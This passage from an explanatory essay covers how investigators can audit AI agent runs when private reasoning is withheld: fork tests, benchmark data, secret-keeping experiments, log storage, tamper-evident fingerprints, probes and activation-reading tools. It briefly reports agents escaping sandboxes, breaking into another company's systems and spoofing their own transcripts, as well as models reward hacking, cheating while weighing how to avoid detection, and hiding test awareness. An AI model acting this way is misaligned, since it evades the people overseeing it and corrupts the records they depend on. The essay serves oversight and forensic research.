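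None of these results measures how much access to withheld reasoning would help. Chen and colleagues' full logs contain each agent's inputs and outputs, which don't necessarily include its private reasoning. That reasoning could matter because mistakes often begin there. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators examined 486 failures across two sets of tasks and traced 60.7% of those in one set and 57.1% in the other to the reasoning phase. Often the agent had misread what was already in its context. If the log lacks the reasoning, an investigator may see only the action that followed and attribute the mistake to a later step than the one where it began.

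### Whether the members explain the whole

An individualist would object to attributing a decision to the group when an investigator can't trace it to any one agent. On this view, a complete record of the members and their exchanges would be enough to explain the decision.

For prediction, the individualist is right. Let $S_i$ be the effective state of agent $i$, and let $G$ be the state of the harness, including its rules, queued messages and recorded votes. If $H$ is now the history of the whole system, then

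$$P(Y \mid S_1, \dots, S_n, G, X, \theta) = P(Y \mid H, X, \theta)$$

Adding the whole system's history to these parts doesn't improve the prediction. This is true almost by definition, but only if the parts include $G$, which a log of the agents' messages can easily omit.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit accept that a group depends entirely on its members in this way. In *Group Agency* (2011), they reject any mysterious social force beyond the members and how they are organized. They nevertheless argue that some groups are agents, and that we can't easily explain what such groups do if we look only at individuals. Their central example is a vote on connected questions. Suppose three agents review the login bug:

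| | Is the session timeout too short? | Would a short timeout cause this failure? | Should we lengthen the timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the agents accepts each reason for the edit, but a majority also rejects the edit itself. If the harness takes a vote on each reason and acts on the results, the system lengthens the timeout even though two of the three agents advise against it. Of the 64 possible combinations of votes on the two reasons, 16 lead to the edit, and in 6 of those 16 most of the agents would reject it. The agents' views on the edit alone are therefore not enough to determine the system's view on it.

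An individualist can reply that the record contains both the votes and the rule. Anyone who has them can calculate the outcome, so "the system accepted both reasons" is only shorthand.

A defender of group agency can answer that this shorthand explains something a list of votes does not. Suppose the harness stores the accepted reasons and requires later agents to act consistently with them. The operator could then replace all three reviewers, and the system would still treat the timeout as too short. Describing what the system accepts explains why its behavior stays the same when its members change. The individualist will point out that the stored reasons are also in the record, as text in the later agents' prompts. A complete record does rule out extra forces, but the group-level explanation can still be correct and useful.

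When private reasoning is missing from the log, a group can seem to have decided something that none of its members proposed. Suppose every visible message favors a longer timeout, and then the lead agent edits the code that reads the clock. The lead agent could have suspected the clock in 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. In that case, as with a single agent, the surprising edit shows only that the visible log is incomplete. Agents that have no common goal and share only a message queue could produce the same surprise, so it is not evidence of a group agent. A defender of group agency might say that when no one can obtain the reasoning, a description of the group may be the best available way to predict the system. That could justify using the description, but the investigator should still treat the missing reasoning as a possible explanation. Better evidence of a group agent would be that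 the system keeps consistent goals and judgments over time and corrects itself when they conflict.

A shared cache makes it harder to work out how much each member contributed. In Cache-to-Cache, the added term $F_n(C_n, C'_n)$ depends on both models, so no part of it can be credited to the sharer alone. Removing one contribution at a time doesn't solve this. In the invented-names test, the sender has the facts and the receiver has the question. Together they score 100%, but removing either contribution leaves the system guessing, at about 25%. Each contribution therefore seems to be worth about 75 points, although the total gain over guessing is only about 75.

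The individualist can reply that text creates the same problem, since a written fact is also useless without the question. The fusion is also a fixed calculation, so a record of both inputs and the network's weights is enough to work out the combined cache. This reply works for anyone who wants to predict or replay the system, but it helps less with assigning responsibility. In a text system, an investigator can identify the agent that wrote the sentence an edit relied on, but a combined cache may contain no such sentence and no entry that came from only one agent.

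LatentMAS complicates the argument for both sides because its agents are all copies of one model, and each continues from the cache that the last one left. The log can still show which agent produced each cache entry. An individualist could describe the chain as one model whose instructions change three times, leaving no group to explain. A defender of group agency could accept this description and reply that the planner and the critic were never separate members, so the whole system is the only agent that could explain the edit.

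## Testing whether the log is sufficient

A log is sufficient at a given step if adding the withheld items would not change the probabilities of what the agent does next. To test this, an investigator can continue the run from that step many times with the withheld items and many times from the readable log alone, then compare how often the agent takes each action next.

Testing whether the log is sufficient doesn't require reading the withheld items. A developer whose log contains encrypted reasoning blocks can send them back in one condition and leave them out in the other.

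### How to fork a run

1. Choose a step and rebuild the request that the harness sent at that point.
2. Make a second version of the request without the withheld items.
3. Decide which kinds of next action to count, before looking at any results.
4. Send both versions many times, alternating between them, with the same model and settings.
5. Stop each continuation at its first tool call or final message, and compare the counts.

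On models that support it, OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting can replace the second version. The value `all_turns` includes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and `current_turn` omits it. Anthropic's context-editing option `clear_thinking_20251015` serves the same purpose. These settings work between turns, but the invented run is a single turn, so its developer would have to delete the reasoning items from the request. Some providers reject requests edited this way.

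A commercial model returns its reasoning and its next action in one response, so in both conditions it produces new reasoning before it acts. The test therefore measures the influence of reasoning from earlier calls. With an open-weight model, the investigator can also fork the run between the current reasoning and the action.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer forks the invented run at its third call, after 5,500 reasoning tokens, and the service accepts a request without them. The developer makes 100 continuations in each condition:

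| Next action | With the withheld reasoning | From the readable log alone |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `auth.py` | 72 | 51 |
| Edit the code that reads the clock | 8 | 12 |
| Run the login test again | 20 | 37 |

The total variation distance summarizes how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.21 + 0.04 + 0.17) = 0.21$$

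A distance of 0 means the distributions are the same, and 1 means they have no action in common. At 0.21, someone who saw a single action could correctly guess which condition it came from at most about 60% of the time.

By chance alone, the distance between two samples of 100 from a single distribution like this one would average about 0.07. A chi-squared test compares each count with the count we would expect if both conditions had the same probabilities. Here the statistic is 9.46 with two degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.009), so identical distributions would produce a difference at least this large about 9 times in 1,000. For edits to `auth.py` alone, the drop is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 34.

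If the conditions differ only in the missing reasoning, the readable log is not sufficient at this step. The result doesn't show what the reasoning contained, which part of it mattered, or whether the agent would have reached a different diagnosis. Most of the difference comes from 17 additional reruns of the test, and an agent that repeats a check may still edit `auth.py` afterward. To find out, the developer would have to let the continuations run for several more steps.

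### Why one continuation or one step is not enough

If a developer runs just one continuation from the readable log and it edits `auth.py` as the original run did, the match is only weak evidence that the log is sufficient. If we treat the counts as probabilities, a sufficient log would produce this match 72% of the time, and the readable log, which is not sufficient, would produce it 51% of the time. The match is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with a sufficient log.

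Even 100 continuations can miss a rare action. If an agent would delete a database in 2% of continuations, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 will contain the deletion.

Matching distributions at one step don't show that the log is sufficient for the rest of the run, because the definition covers every possible continuation, including messages the user hasn't sent yet. Suppose the model edits `auth.py` equally often with and without the withheld reasoning, and then the test fails again. If the model has the reasoning, its earlier suspicion about the clock is still in context and it turns to that next, whereas without the reasoning it starts its diagnosis over.

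Small differences can also add up. If the probabilities differ by 0.02 at each of 40 steps, sampling 100 continuations per step would rarely reveal the difference, but the distributions over whole runs could differ by as much as $1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$.

Testing many steps causes the opposite problem, false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, an investigator who tests 20 steps should expect one even if the log is sufficient at all of them. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests fixes this, but the threshold then drops to 0.25%, and the example's p-value of 0.009 would no longer count as significant.

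### Scores with and without earlier reasoning

Developers have run a coarser version of this test by comparing scores on whole tasks. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, drops reasoning between calls, while its newer Responses API can keep it. Tau-bench tests an agent that serves a simulated customer over several turns. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5% better on this benchmark through the newer interface, and credits the gain entirely to preserved reasoning. The Decoder, citing OpenAI's prompting guide, gives the scores as 73.9% and 78.2%.

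MiniMax (2025), a Chinese company, published larger gains for its open-weight model M2. OpenAI reported the largest relative gain in July 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing:

| Model and benchmark | Earlier reasoning dropped | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Tau-bench | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| M2, Tau² (a successor to Tau-bench) | 64 | 87 |
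| M2, BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| M2, GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| M2, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3 | 38.3, with compaction |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games | 62.7 | 99.9, with compaction |

Running a model in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness resembles continuing from a readable log. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness gave the model its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The model interpreted each game anew after every action and used six times as many output tokens as it did with its reasoning kept. But the official harness also discarded the oldest messages when the history grew too long, while OpenAI's version compacted them, so we can't tell how much of the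 gain came from keeping the reasoning.

The companies in this table have products to sell. Goedecke's *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces* gives commercial reasons not to take OpenAI's promotion of the interface at face value. MiniMax wanted to explain why some users had trouble with M2. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it mainly blames Chat Completions, a widely used interface that gives developers no way to send earlier reasoning back. It adds that many applications also leave the reasoning out when they use Anthropic's interface, which does support it. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, but they too combine preserved reasoning with compaction (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its official scores, arguing that a standard setup without provider-specific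 settings makes comparisons fair.

Tests by outside researchers gave more mixed results. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight models on tool-use tasks of two to eight turns, first keeping all earlier reasoning and then, in a separate condition, deleting the reasoning from previous turns. Deletion cut Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate from 51.8% to 0.5%. Three Qwen3 models changed by at most 3.1 percentage points, and a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.9% to 4.9%. Size didn't predict the effect. Among three models with 32 billion weights, one lost 51.3 points, another lost 1.3 and the third gained 0.2.

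These results depend on the setup as well as the model. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the same family of tasks and reports that keeping the reasoning helps Qwen3-8B by roughly 3% to 5%, whereas Li and colleagues found no clear effect for that model. Small samples may explain some such conflicts. An earlier test of GLM-Z1-32B on 40 tasks showed a 10-point benefit, which shrank to 1.3 points when Li and colleagues used 794 tasks.

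Preserving a model's reasoning can lower its performance, although Anthropic tells developers that preserving thinking blocks has no negative effect on its models' performance. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), preserved reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average scores on three of four conversational tasks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) suggests one way this can happen. Removing a model's past responses from multi-turn math conversations partly restored its accuracy, because mistakes in early responses had carried over into later ones.

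Equal scores don't mean equal behavior either. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its earlier reasoning, but it made 6 tool calls with it and 410 without it. Someone who compared only success rates would conclude that the deleted reasoning hadn't mattered. The fork test compares actions, so it can detect such a difference.

### Reasoning now and reasoning kept from before

A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can often reach the same conclusions again. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measures this separately from the effect of reasoning at the current step. In its task, an agent has to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The agent occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed. The message doesn't include the new setting, but the agent can always calculate it from the history.

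When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2%, whether or not it kept its earlier reasoning. But in episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

The reasoning just before an action had a much stronger influence. Mouseli and Moayedi made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its original reasoning, but it did so in 43 cases when given the reasoning from the unlocked version. When they held the reasoning constant, changing the history altered this decision in at most two pairs.

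An outsider who forks a commercial model's run may find no difference between the conditions, even if the withheld text just before the recorded action almost determined that action.

### Choices that exist only in private text

An agent can't recover an arbitrary choice by re-examining the evidence. Researchers have isolated this case by asking models to choose a secret and then answer questions about it.

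Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (first released as *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*), told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. After a stock reply confirming that the model had done so, they asked about one number, such as "Is it 4?", and repeated this 200 times for each number. If the model had fixed a number beforehand, it would say yes to $i$ exactly when its number was $i$, so

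$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1$$

Seven models had a total of zero because they answered no to every number. DeepSeek-R1's total was 0.64. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the correct total of 1, but its total was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when it had twenty. A total near 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model has chosen a number.

We shouldn't expect a random choice here, because the software running a standard transformer makes random draws only when it selects tokens, and the stock reply gives every repetition the same tokens. A model might always settle on 7 after this prompt, but then the prompt and weights determine the number, and the log is sufficient. If the number is supposed to vary between conversations, no number exists until the model writes one.

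Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. This is weaker evidence that GPT-4o hadn't picked an object, because it finished only 27.5% of games without a contradiction even when it was told the object and the correct rankings.

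Private reasoning changed the results of their third test, a number trick. The model picks four numbers, rearranges them over several turns and removes all but one. If it has tracked them correctly, the last number matches one it set aside earlier. Most ordinary models almost never got a match, while DeepSeek-R1 got one in all 150 trials. But a reasoning model can invent the four numbers at the final question and then work through the steps, so a match doesn't prove that it chose them at the start.

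In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) designed a test to tell these cases apart. They first proved that an agent with only the public conversation can't leave more than one secret possible and also always answer consistently with the one it chose. Suppose the letters guessed so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player asks whether the word contains an A. The agent must say yes if it chose "jazz" and no if it chose "fuzz". But if it has only the conversation, which is the same in both cases, its probability of saying yes is also the same, so in at least one case it will sometimes be wrong.

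They then let models host the game for four turns and forked the conversation. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In the others they asked about five candidate words, including the revealed one, all of which fit the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. They also ran a version in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness. Across four open-weight models, with 50 games for each model and method, the pass rates were:

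| What the agent keeps between turns | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Public conversation and a standard memory system | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, which it rewrites every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. A private scratchpad works because it turns the choice into text that later tokens can depend on. It doesn't always help, because Qwen3-32B often revealed the illness during the conversation.

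Baldelli and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also failed at hangman when running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But newer models that keep their reasoning across turns could store the secret word in their encrypted blocks. The public messages would then be an insufficient log, because games with different secret words could have identical messages up to the same turn.

A secret can also come from training. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies 21 versions of a small model, each trained to give clues about a particular word without writing it. In 17 of them, the word was among the top four candidates for some region of the model's activations. This secret exists before the model writes it, but it is in the weights, so the log doesn't need to contain it.

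Coding agents also make arbitrary choices in their hidden reasoning, such as which of two equally good libraries to use or which of three suspect files to check first. If the choice hasn't yet appeared in a message or tool call, an agent continuing from the readable log will have to choose again and may choose differently.

### Other reasons the two conditions can differ

A model that has always trained with its earlier reasoning in place may do badly when that reasoning is deleted, even if no useful information is lost. This could partly explain Baichuan-M2-32B's collapse. The default templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning, so for those models the unfamiliar condition is keeping it.

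With an open-weight model, the investigator can add controls. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the model's current reasoning with an equal number of dots and, separately, with reasoning from another episode. Neither replacement reproduced the benefit of the model's own reasoning, so the benefit depended on the content. An investigator could make the same replacements to the earlier reasoning in a log.

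Another approach avoids the unfamiliar format and works even when the reasoning blocks are encrypted. Suppose the agent's first response was only a call to run the login test. The investigator sends the original prompt 200 times and keeps every response that makes exactly the same call, along with its hidden reasoning. The investigator then adds the recorded test output to each and lets the model continue. The resulting actions follow the average $P(Y \mid V)$ from the definition, and the investigator compares them with continuations from the original reasoning to see whether that reasoning mattered. This is practical only early in a run and when the visible output is short, because a long message will almost never recur word for word.

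Providers can also change either condition without an error message. If the server drops the blocks the developer sends back, both conditions lack the reasoning and the test will show no difference. The fields that report dropped items and the input token counts can reveal this. Anthropic may also turn off thinking for a request if the developer changes the thinking mode partway through a turn. If that happens in only one condition, the test compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't, and reasoning made a tenfold difference in Mouseli and Moayedi's task. The investigator should check that new thinking blocks appear about equally often in both conditions.

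The model may have changed since the original run. The procedure alternates between conditions because, if all of one ran in March and all of the other in April, the effect of a model update could be mistaken for the effect of the missing reasoning. Alternating also spreads small numerical variations evenly across the conditions. If the provider has retired the original model, its successor may be unable to read the old blocks, and any result would apply only to the successor.

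If each continuation stops at its first action, no tools have to run. Longer continuations need the files, databases and websites as they were at the fork, and each needs its own copy so that its edits don't affect the others. In the invented run, a saved disk image can restore the code, but the login test fails only after an hour of uptime, so the developer would have to recreate or simulate that hour. For actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email, the harness should return a simulated result, though the model may behave differently if it can tell that the result is simulated.

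## Choosing what to store and who may read it

An operator who wants a better log has to set it up before the run, because servers soon delete their caches and some providers return reasoning only with the response. Exact tokens and encrypted reasoning blocks take up very little space and are enough to answer most later questions. Activations and caches take up thousands of times more space and are worth keeping mainly when nobody could recompute them later.

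### Tokens, settings and encrypted blocks

Anyone running an open-weight model should start by storing the token IDs, the settings that a replay needs, the random seed and a note of anything the harness or server removed from the context. The token IDs take only 92 kilobytes for the invented run, and the other items add a few kilobytes. The weights are much larger, at 671 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 if each of its 671 billion weights takes one byte, but one copy is enough for every run of that model.

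A replay is impossible if the model is no longer available, as investigators found after an incident in July 2026. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) writes in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR reported that neither it nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the main model involved. While that remains true, nobody can recompute what the model was doing internally, however complete the transcripts are.

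An operator using a hosted model should store every encrypted reasoning block, unchanged and in order, along with the fields that report dropped items and token counts. At about four characters per token, the invented run's 8,000 reasoning tokens come to 32 kilobytes of text, or about 43 kilobytes in the printable encoding these blocks normally use. The blocks can show what the agent was considering only if the provider still has the decryption key and agrees to use it, so the operator should ask about both before relying on the blocks.

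An ID that points to reasoning on the provider's servers is a poor substitute for a saved copy of that reasoning. OpenAI promises to store data from its Responses API for at least 30 days by default. An operator who saved only IDs and opens an investigation after six weeks may find that the reasoning has been deleted.

### Hashes and activation fingerprints

A log is also more useful if the operator can show that nobody has altered it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. Henry quotes METR's finding that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been "successfully spoofed in some places". METR said the spoofing was all on a small scale, but that it might have missed better attempts.

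A cryptographic hash makes later edits to the log detectable. It is a short code, typically 32 bytes, that changes if even one character of the log changes. The harness can send a hash to a separate machine after each step, and an investigator can later check the log against those hashes. If the agent altered the text before it was hashed, the hash will match the altered version.

A fingerprint of the activations connects the text to the model's computation. An ordinary hash of the activations would fail because of rounding: the smallest difference between the original run and the replay would change the whole code. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, present a fingerprint that tolerates small differences:

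1. After every 32 generated tokens, the software finds the 128 largest numbers in the top layer's activations and notes their positions.
2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding. The coefficients and one extra number take 258 bytes. Storing the pairs directly would take 768.
3. To check a record later, someone replays the tokens in a single prefill and finds the 128 largest numbers again.
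4. They evaluate the stored polynomial at those positions and compare the results with the replayed values.

The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, after 2,048 generated tokens. Among the 64 largest numbers in each vector, 99.2% of the exponents matched exactly in the replay, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096 numbers.

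The checker rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart. In tests on different GPUs and with different attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests.

Like any check by replay, the method can't show that the advertised model wrote the text, because a cheaper model could have generated it. Slight fine-tuning and minor changes to a prompt are also harder to detect, and Ong and colleagues did not test whether the method can detect a compressed cache.

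The invented run needs 278 fingerprints, or about 72 kilobytes, with one for each prompt and one for every 32 generated tokens. The fingerprints don't reveal the agent's reasoning, so a provider could return them with each response and still withhold it. If the provider later disclosed the reasoning to an auditor, a replay on the provider's model would show whether it was the text the model had processed.

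### Monitor scores

Some operators monitor the activations during the run and store only the monitor's score. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built classifiers that detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, September 2026). Storing one four-byte score per token adds 92 kilobytes to the invented run.

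An investigator can use scores to decide which steps to examine first, but only for the kinds of behavior the monitor was built to detect. For example, an investigator can't tell from a reward-hacking score at the agent's third call whether the agent suspected the test's clock. The log should also record the monitor's version and alarm threshold, because a score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without them.

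### Activations and caches

To estimate the size of stored activations, multiply the number of tokens $T$ by the number of layers $L$, the length of each vector $d$ and the number of bytes per number $b$:

$$\text{size} = T \times L \times d \times b$$

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the model has 61 layers, and they round its vector length to 7,000 from the 7,168 in its published configuration. At two bytes per number, the outputs of all layers for the invented run take $23{,}000 \times 61 \times 7{,}168 \times 2$ bytes, or about 20.1 gigabytes.

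The cache is smaller, and its size depends heavily on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its attention heads into one short vector per layer. Zhao and colleagues put its cache at 70,272 bytes per token, which works out to 576 numbers per layer. Llama 3.1 405B uses 516,096 bytes per token, more than seven times as much.

| What to store | Size for the invented run | Question it can answer later | What the investigator needs |
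|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs and settings | About 100 KB | What did the model read and write, and how likely was each choice? | The weights |
| Encrypted reasoning blocks | About 43 KB | What did the hidden reasoning contain? | The provider's cooperation |
| Activation fingerprints | About 72 KB | Did this model process this text? | All the tokens and the weights |
| Scores from one monitor | 92 KB | Did a particular warning sign appear, and when? | The monitor's error rates |
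| Outputs of one DeepSeek-V3 layer | 330 MB | What can a probe or other tool find at this layer? | A tool made for this model |
| Full cache, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6 GB | What might the agent have done next? | The weights and settings |
| Full cache, Llama 3.1 405B | 11.9 GB | The same | The weights and settings |
| Outputs of all DeepSeek-V3 layers | 20.1 GB | What can any tool find at any layer, including tools invented later? | A tool made for this model |

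One run's activations fit on an ordinary laptop. An operator with 10,000 such runs a day would collect less than a gigabyte of token IDs daily but about 201 terabytes of layer outputs. Over six months, the totals would reach about 168 gigabytes of IDs and 37,000 terabytes of layer outputs.

If the run can be replayed, stored activations save computing time and avoid rounding differences but add little else. They are worth the space when they can't be recomputed from the text alone, as with latent reasoning that includes random draws, a cache received from another agent, or a server that evicts cache entries based on their content. They are also worth keeping if the operator expects to lose access to the model, although an investigator would still need a tool trained on that model to interpret them.

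A cache and a set of layer outputs have different uses. Someone with the cache and the weights can continue the run or ask the agent questions from that point. The reading tools described below work on layer outputs, which can't always be recovered from a cache. DeepSeek-V3, for example, caches 576 numbers per layer, and these generally can't be converted back into the 7,168 they came from.

Operators can save space by storing activations only where they are likely to matter. In the invented run, storing the outputs of all 61 layers for the last 100 tokens before each of the three tool calls would take about 262 megabytes, roughly 1% of the full set. Operators can also keep everything for a week, then delete it unless a monitor has raised an alarm or someone has reported a problem.

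### Probes and activation oracles

A stored activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a person looking at it learns nothing. The simplest tool for reading it is a linear probe, which multiplies the vector $h$ by a set of trained weights $w$, adds a constant $c$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from labeled examples, such as runs with and without reward hacking, and adjust $w$ and $c$ until the probe separates the two groups. A probe is fast enough to run on every token. However, it answers just one yes-or-no question, and it may have learned a difference between the groups other than the labeled one, as could have happened in Ramjee's experiment with the arming token.

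An activation oracle can answer many questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The investigator writes a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a stored vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

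The scaling gives the stored vector the same length as the vector it is added to, so the oracle can take vectors from different layers without further adjustment. The oracle then answers in words. Its training data had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 GPU hours on a faster GPU for one with 70 billion.

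Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that someone had trained to hide something. The answer never appeared in the text the models were processing, so the oracles couldn't simply repeat that text:

| What the model hides | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word it gives hints about | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| An instruction it received in coded form | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
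| Facts about invented people, open-weight models | About 14% | About 5% for a copy without the training |

The oracles did better in the comparisons, but they still gave a wrong answer or none four fifths of the time when asked for the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess incorrectly and have not learned to express uncertainty. They also found that prompting the model worked well for detecting hallucinations, so reading the activations isn't always worth the effort.

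*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle tested on ordinary text might reconstruct the surrounding words from the activation and answer from those words alone. In the invented run, an oracle could answer "a failing login test" after recovering the test output, which the log already contains, and reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

An oracle can also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can cause this for particular concepts. If an oracle's answer is that the agent never considered the clock, an investigator should therefore treat that answer as cautiously as a summary that doesn't mention the clock.

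Before using an oracle, an investigator can measure its errors on runs whose reasoning is known. Suppose an oracle outputs "the agent suspected the clock" in 60% of the runs where the reasoning contains that suspicion and in 30% of the runs where it doesn't. An investigator who started with a 30% estimate would raise it to only about 46% after a positive answer, compared with 90% after reading the summary that mentioned the clock in the earlier example.

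### Tools that describe activations in words

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that needs neither labeled examples nor a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation into a description. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

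$$z = V(h), \qquad \hat h = R(z)$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. The description $z$ is the only path from $h$ to $\hat h$, so the verbalizer has to put information about the activation into words, but the objective doesn't require those words to be true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* also reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that the tool's descriptions indicated the model was considering how to avoid detection. Researchers also used the descriptions to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and found that the training data was responsible.

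Other researchers doubt that individual statements in these descriptions are reliable. Suppose the verbalizer, given an activation from the invented run, writes "the agent suspects the clock after a failed login test". If replacing "clock" with "timeout" barely changes the vector the reconstructor produces, training did not penalize the verbalizer for choosing the wrong word. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released verbalizer for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The reconstruction was much better than chance overall, but it depended on as few as 2% of the specific claims. The descriptions conveyed the gist of the input but could get details wrong.

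*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations more accurately. A description can therefore identify an activation without being the best account of what it contains. This is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic itself found most of the claims in the explanations implausible.

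The findings about test awareness have better support because Anthropic also checked them by comparing test transcripts with real use, editing prompts to make them more realistic, and altering the activations to strengthen or weaken the awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* acknowledges that the measure moved in the expected direction each time. An investigator who reads "suspects the clock" should run a similar check, such as rerunning the agent with test output that rules out a clock error and seeing whether the phrase disappears.

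An investigator should also read many positions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to fine-tuned copies of the models they were trained on. Each copy concealed a secret word, which the explanations stated at only 14% to 27% of positions. At 14%, an investigator who read one position would usually miss the word, while one who read 20 independent positions would miss it only about 5% of the time. Neighboring positions are not independent, so the real chance of missing it is higher, but the result is still a reason to store more than one vector per step.

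The tools are improving. Dingeto proposes changing the model so that probes can check chosen kinds of content. With this change, a probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without it. The developer must make the change before the run for it to help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduce false claims and let the verbalizer use several layers and positions at once. They also found that training a verbalizer improves its performance on every auditing task at first, but longer training can make it worse at some of them.

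In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now works mainly on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on turning activations into text, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

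Operators have reason to store activations because the tools for interpreting them may have improved by the time an incident comes to light. For now, investigators should treat the tools' output as leads to test.

### What standards and law require

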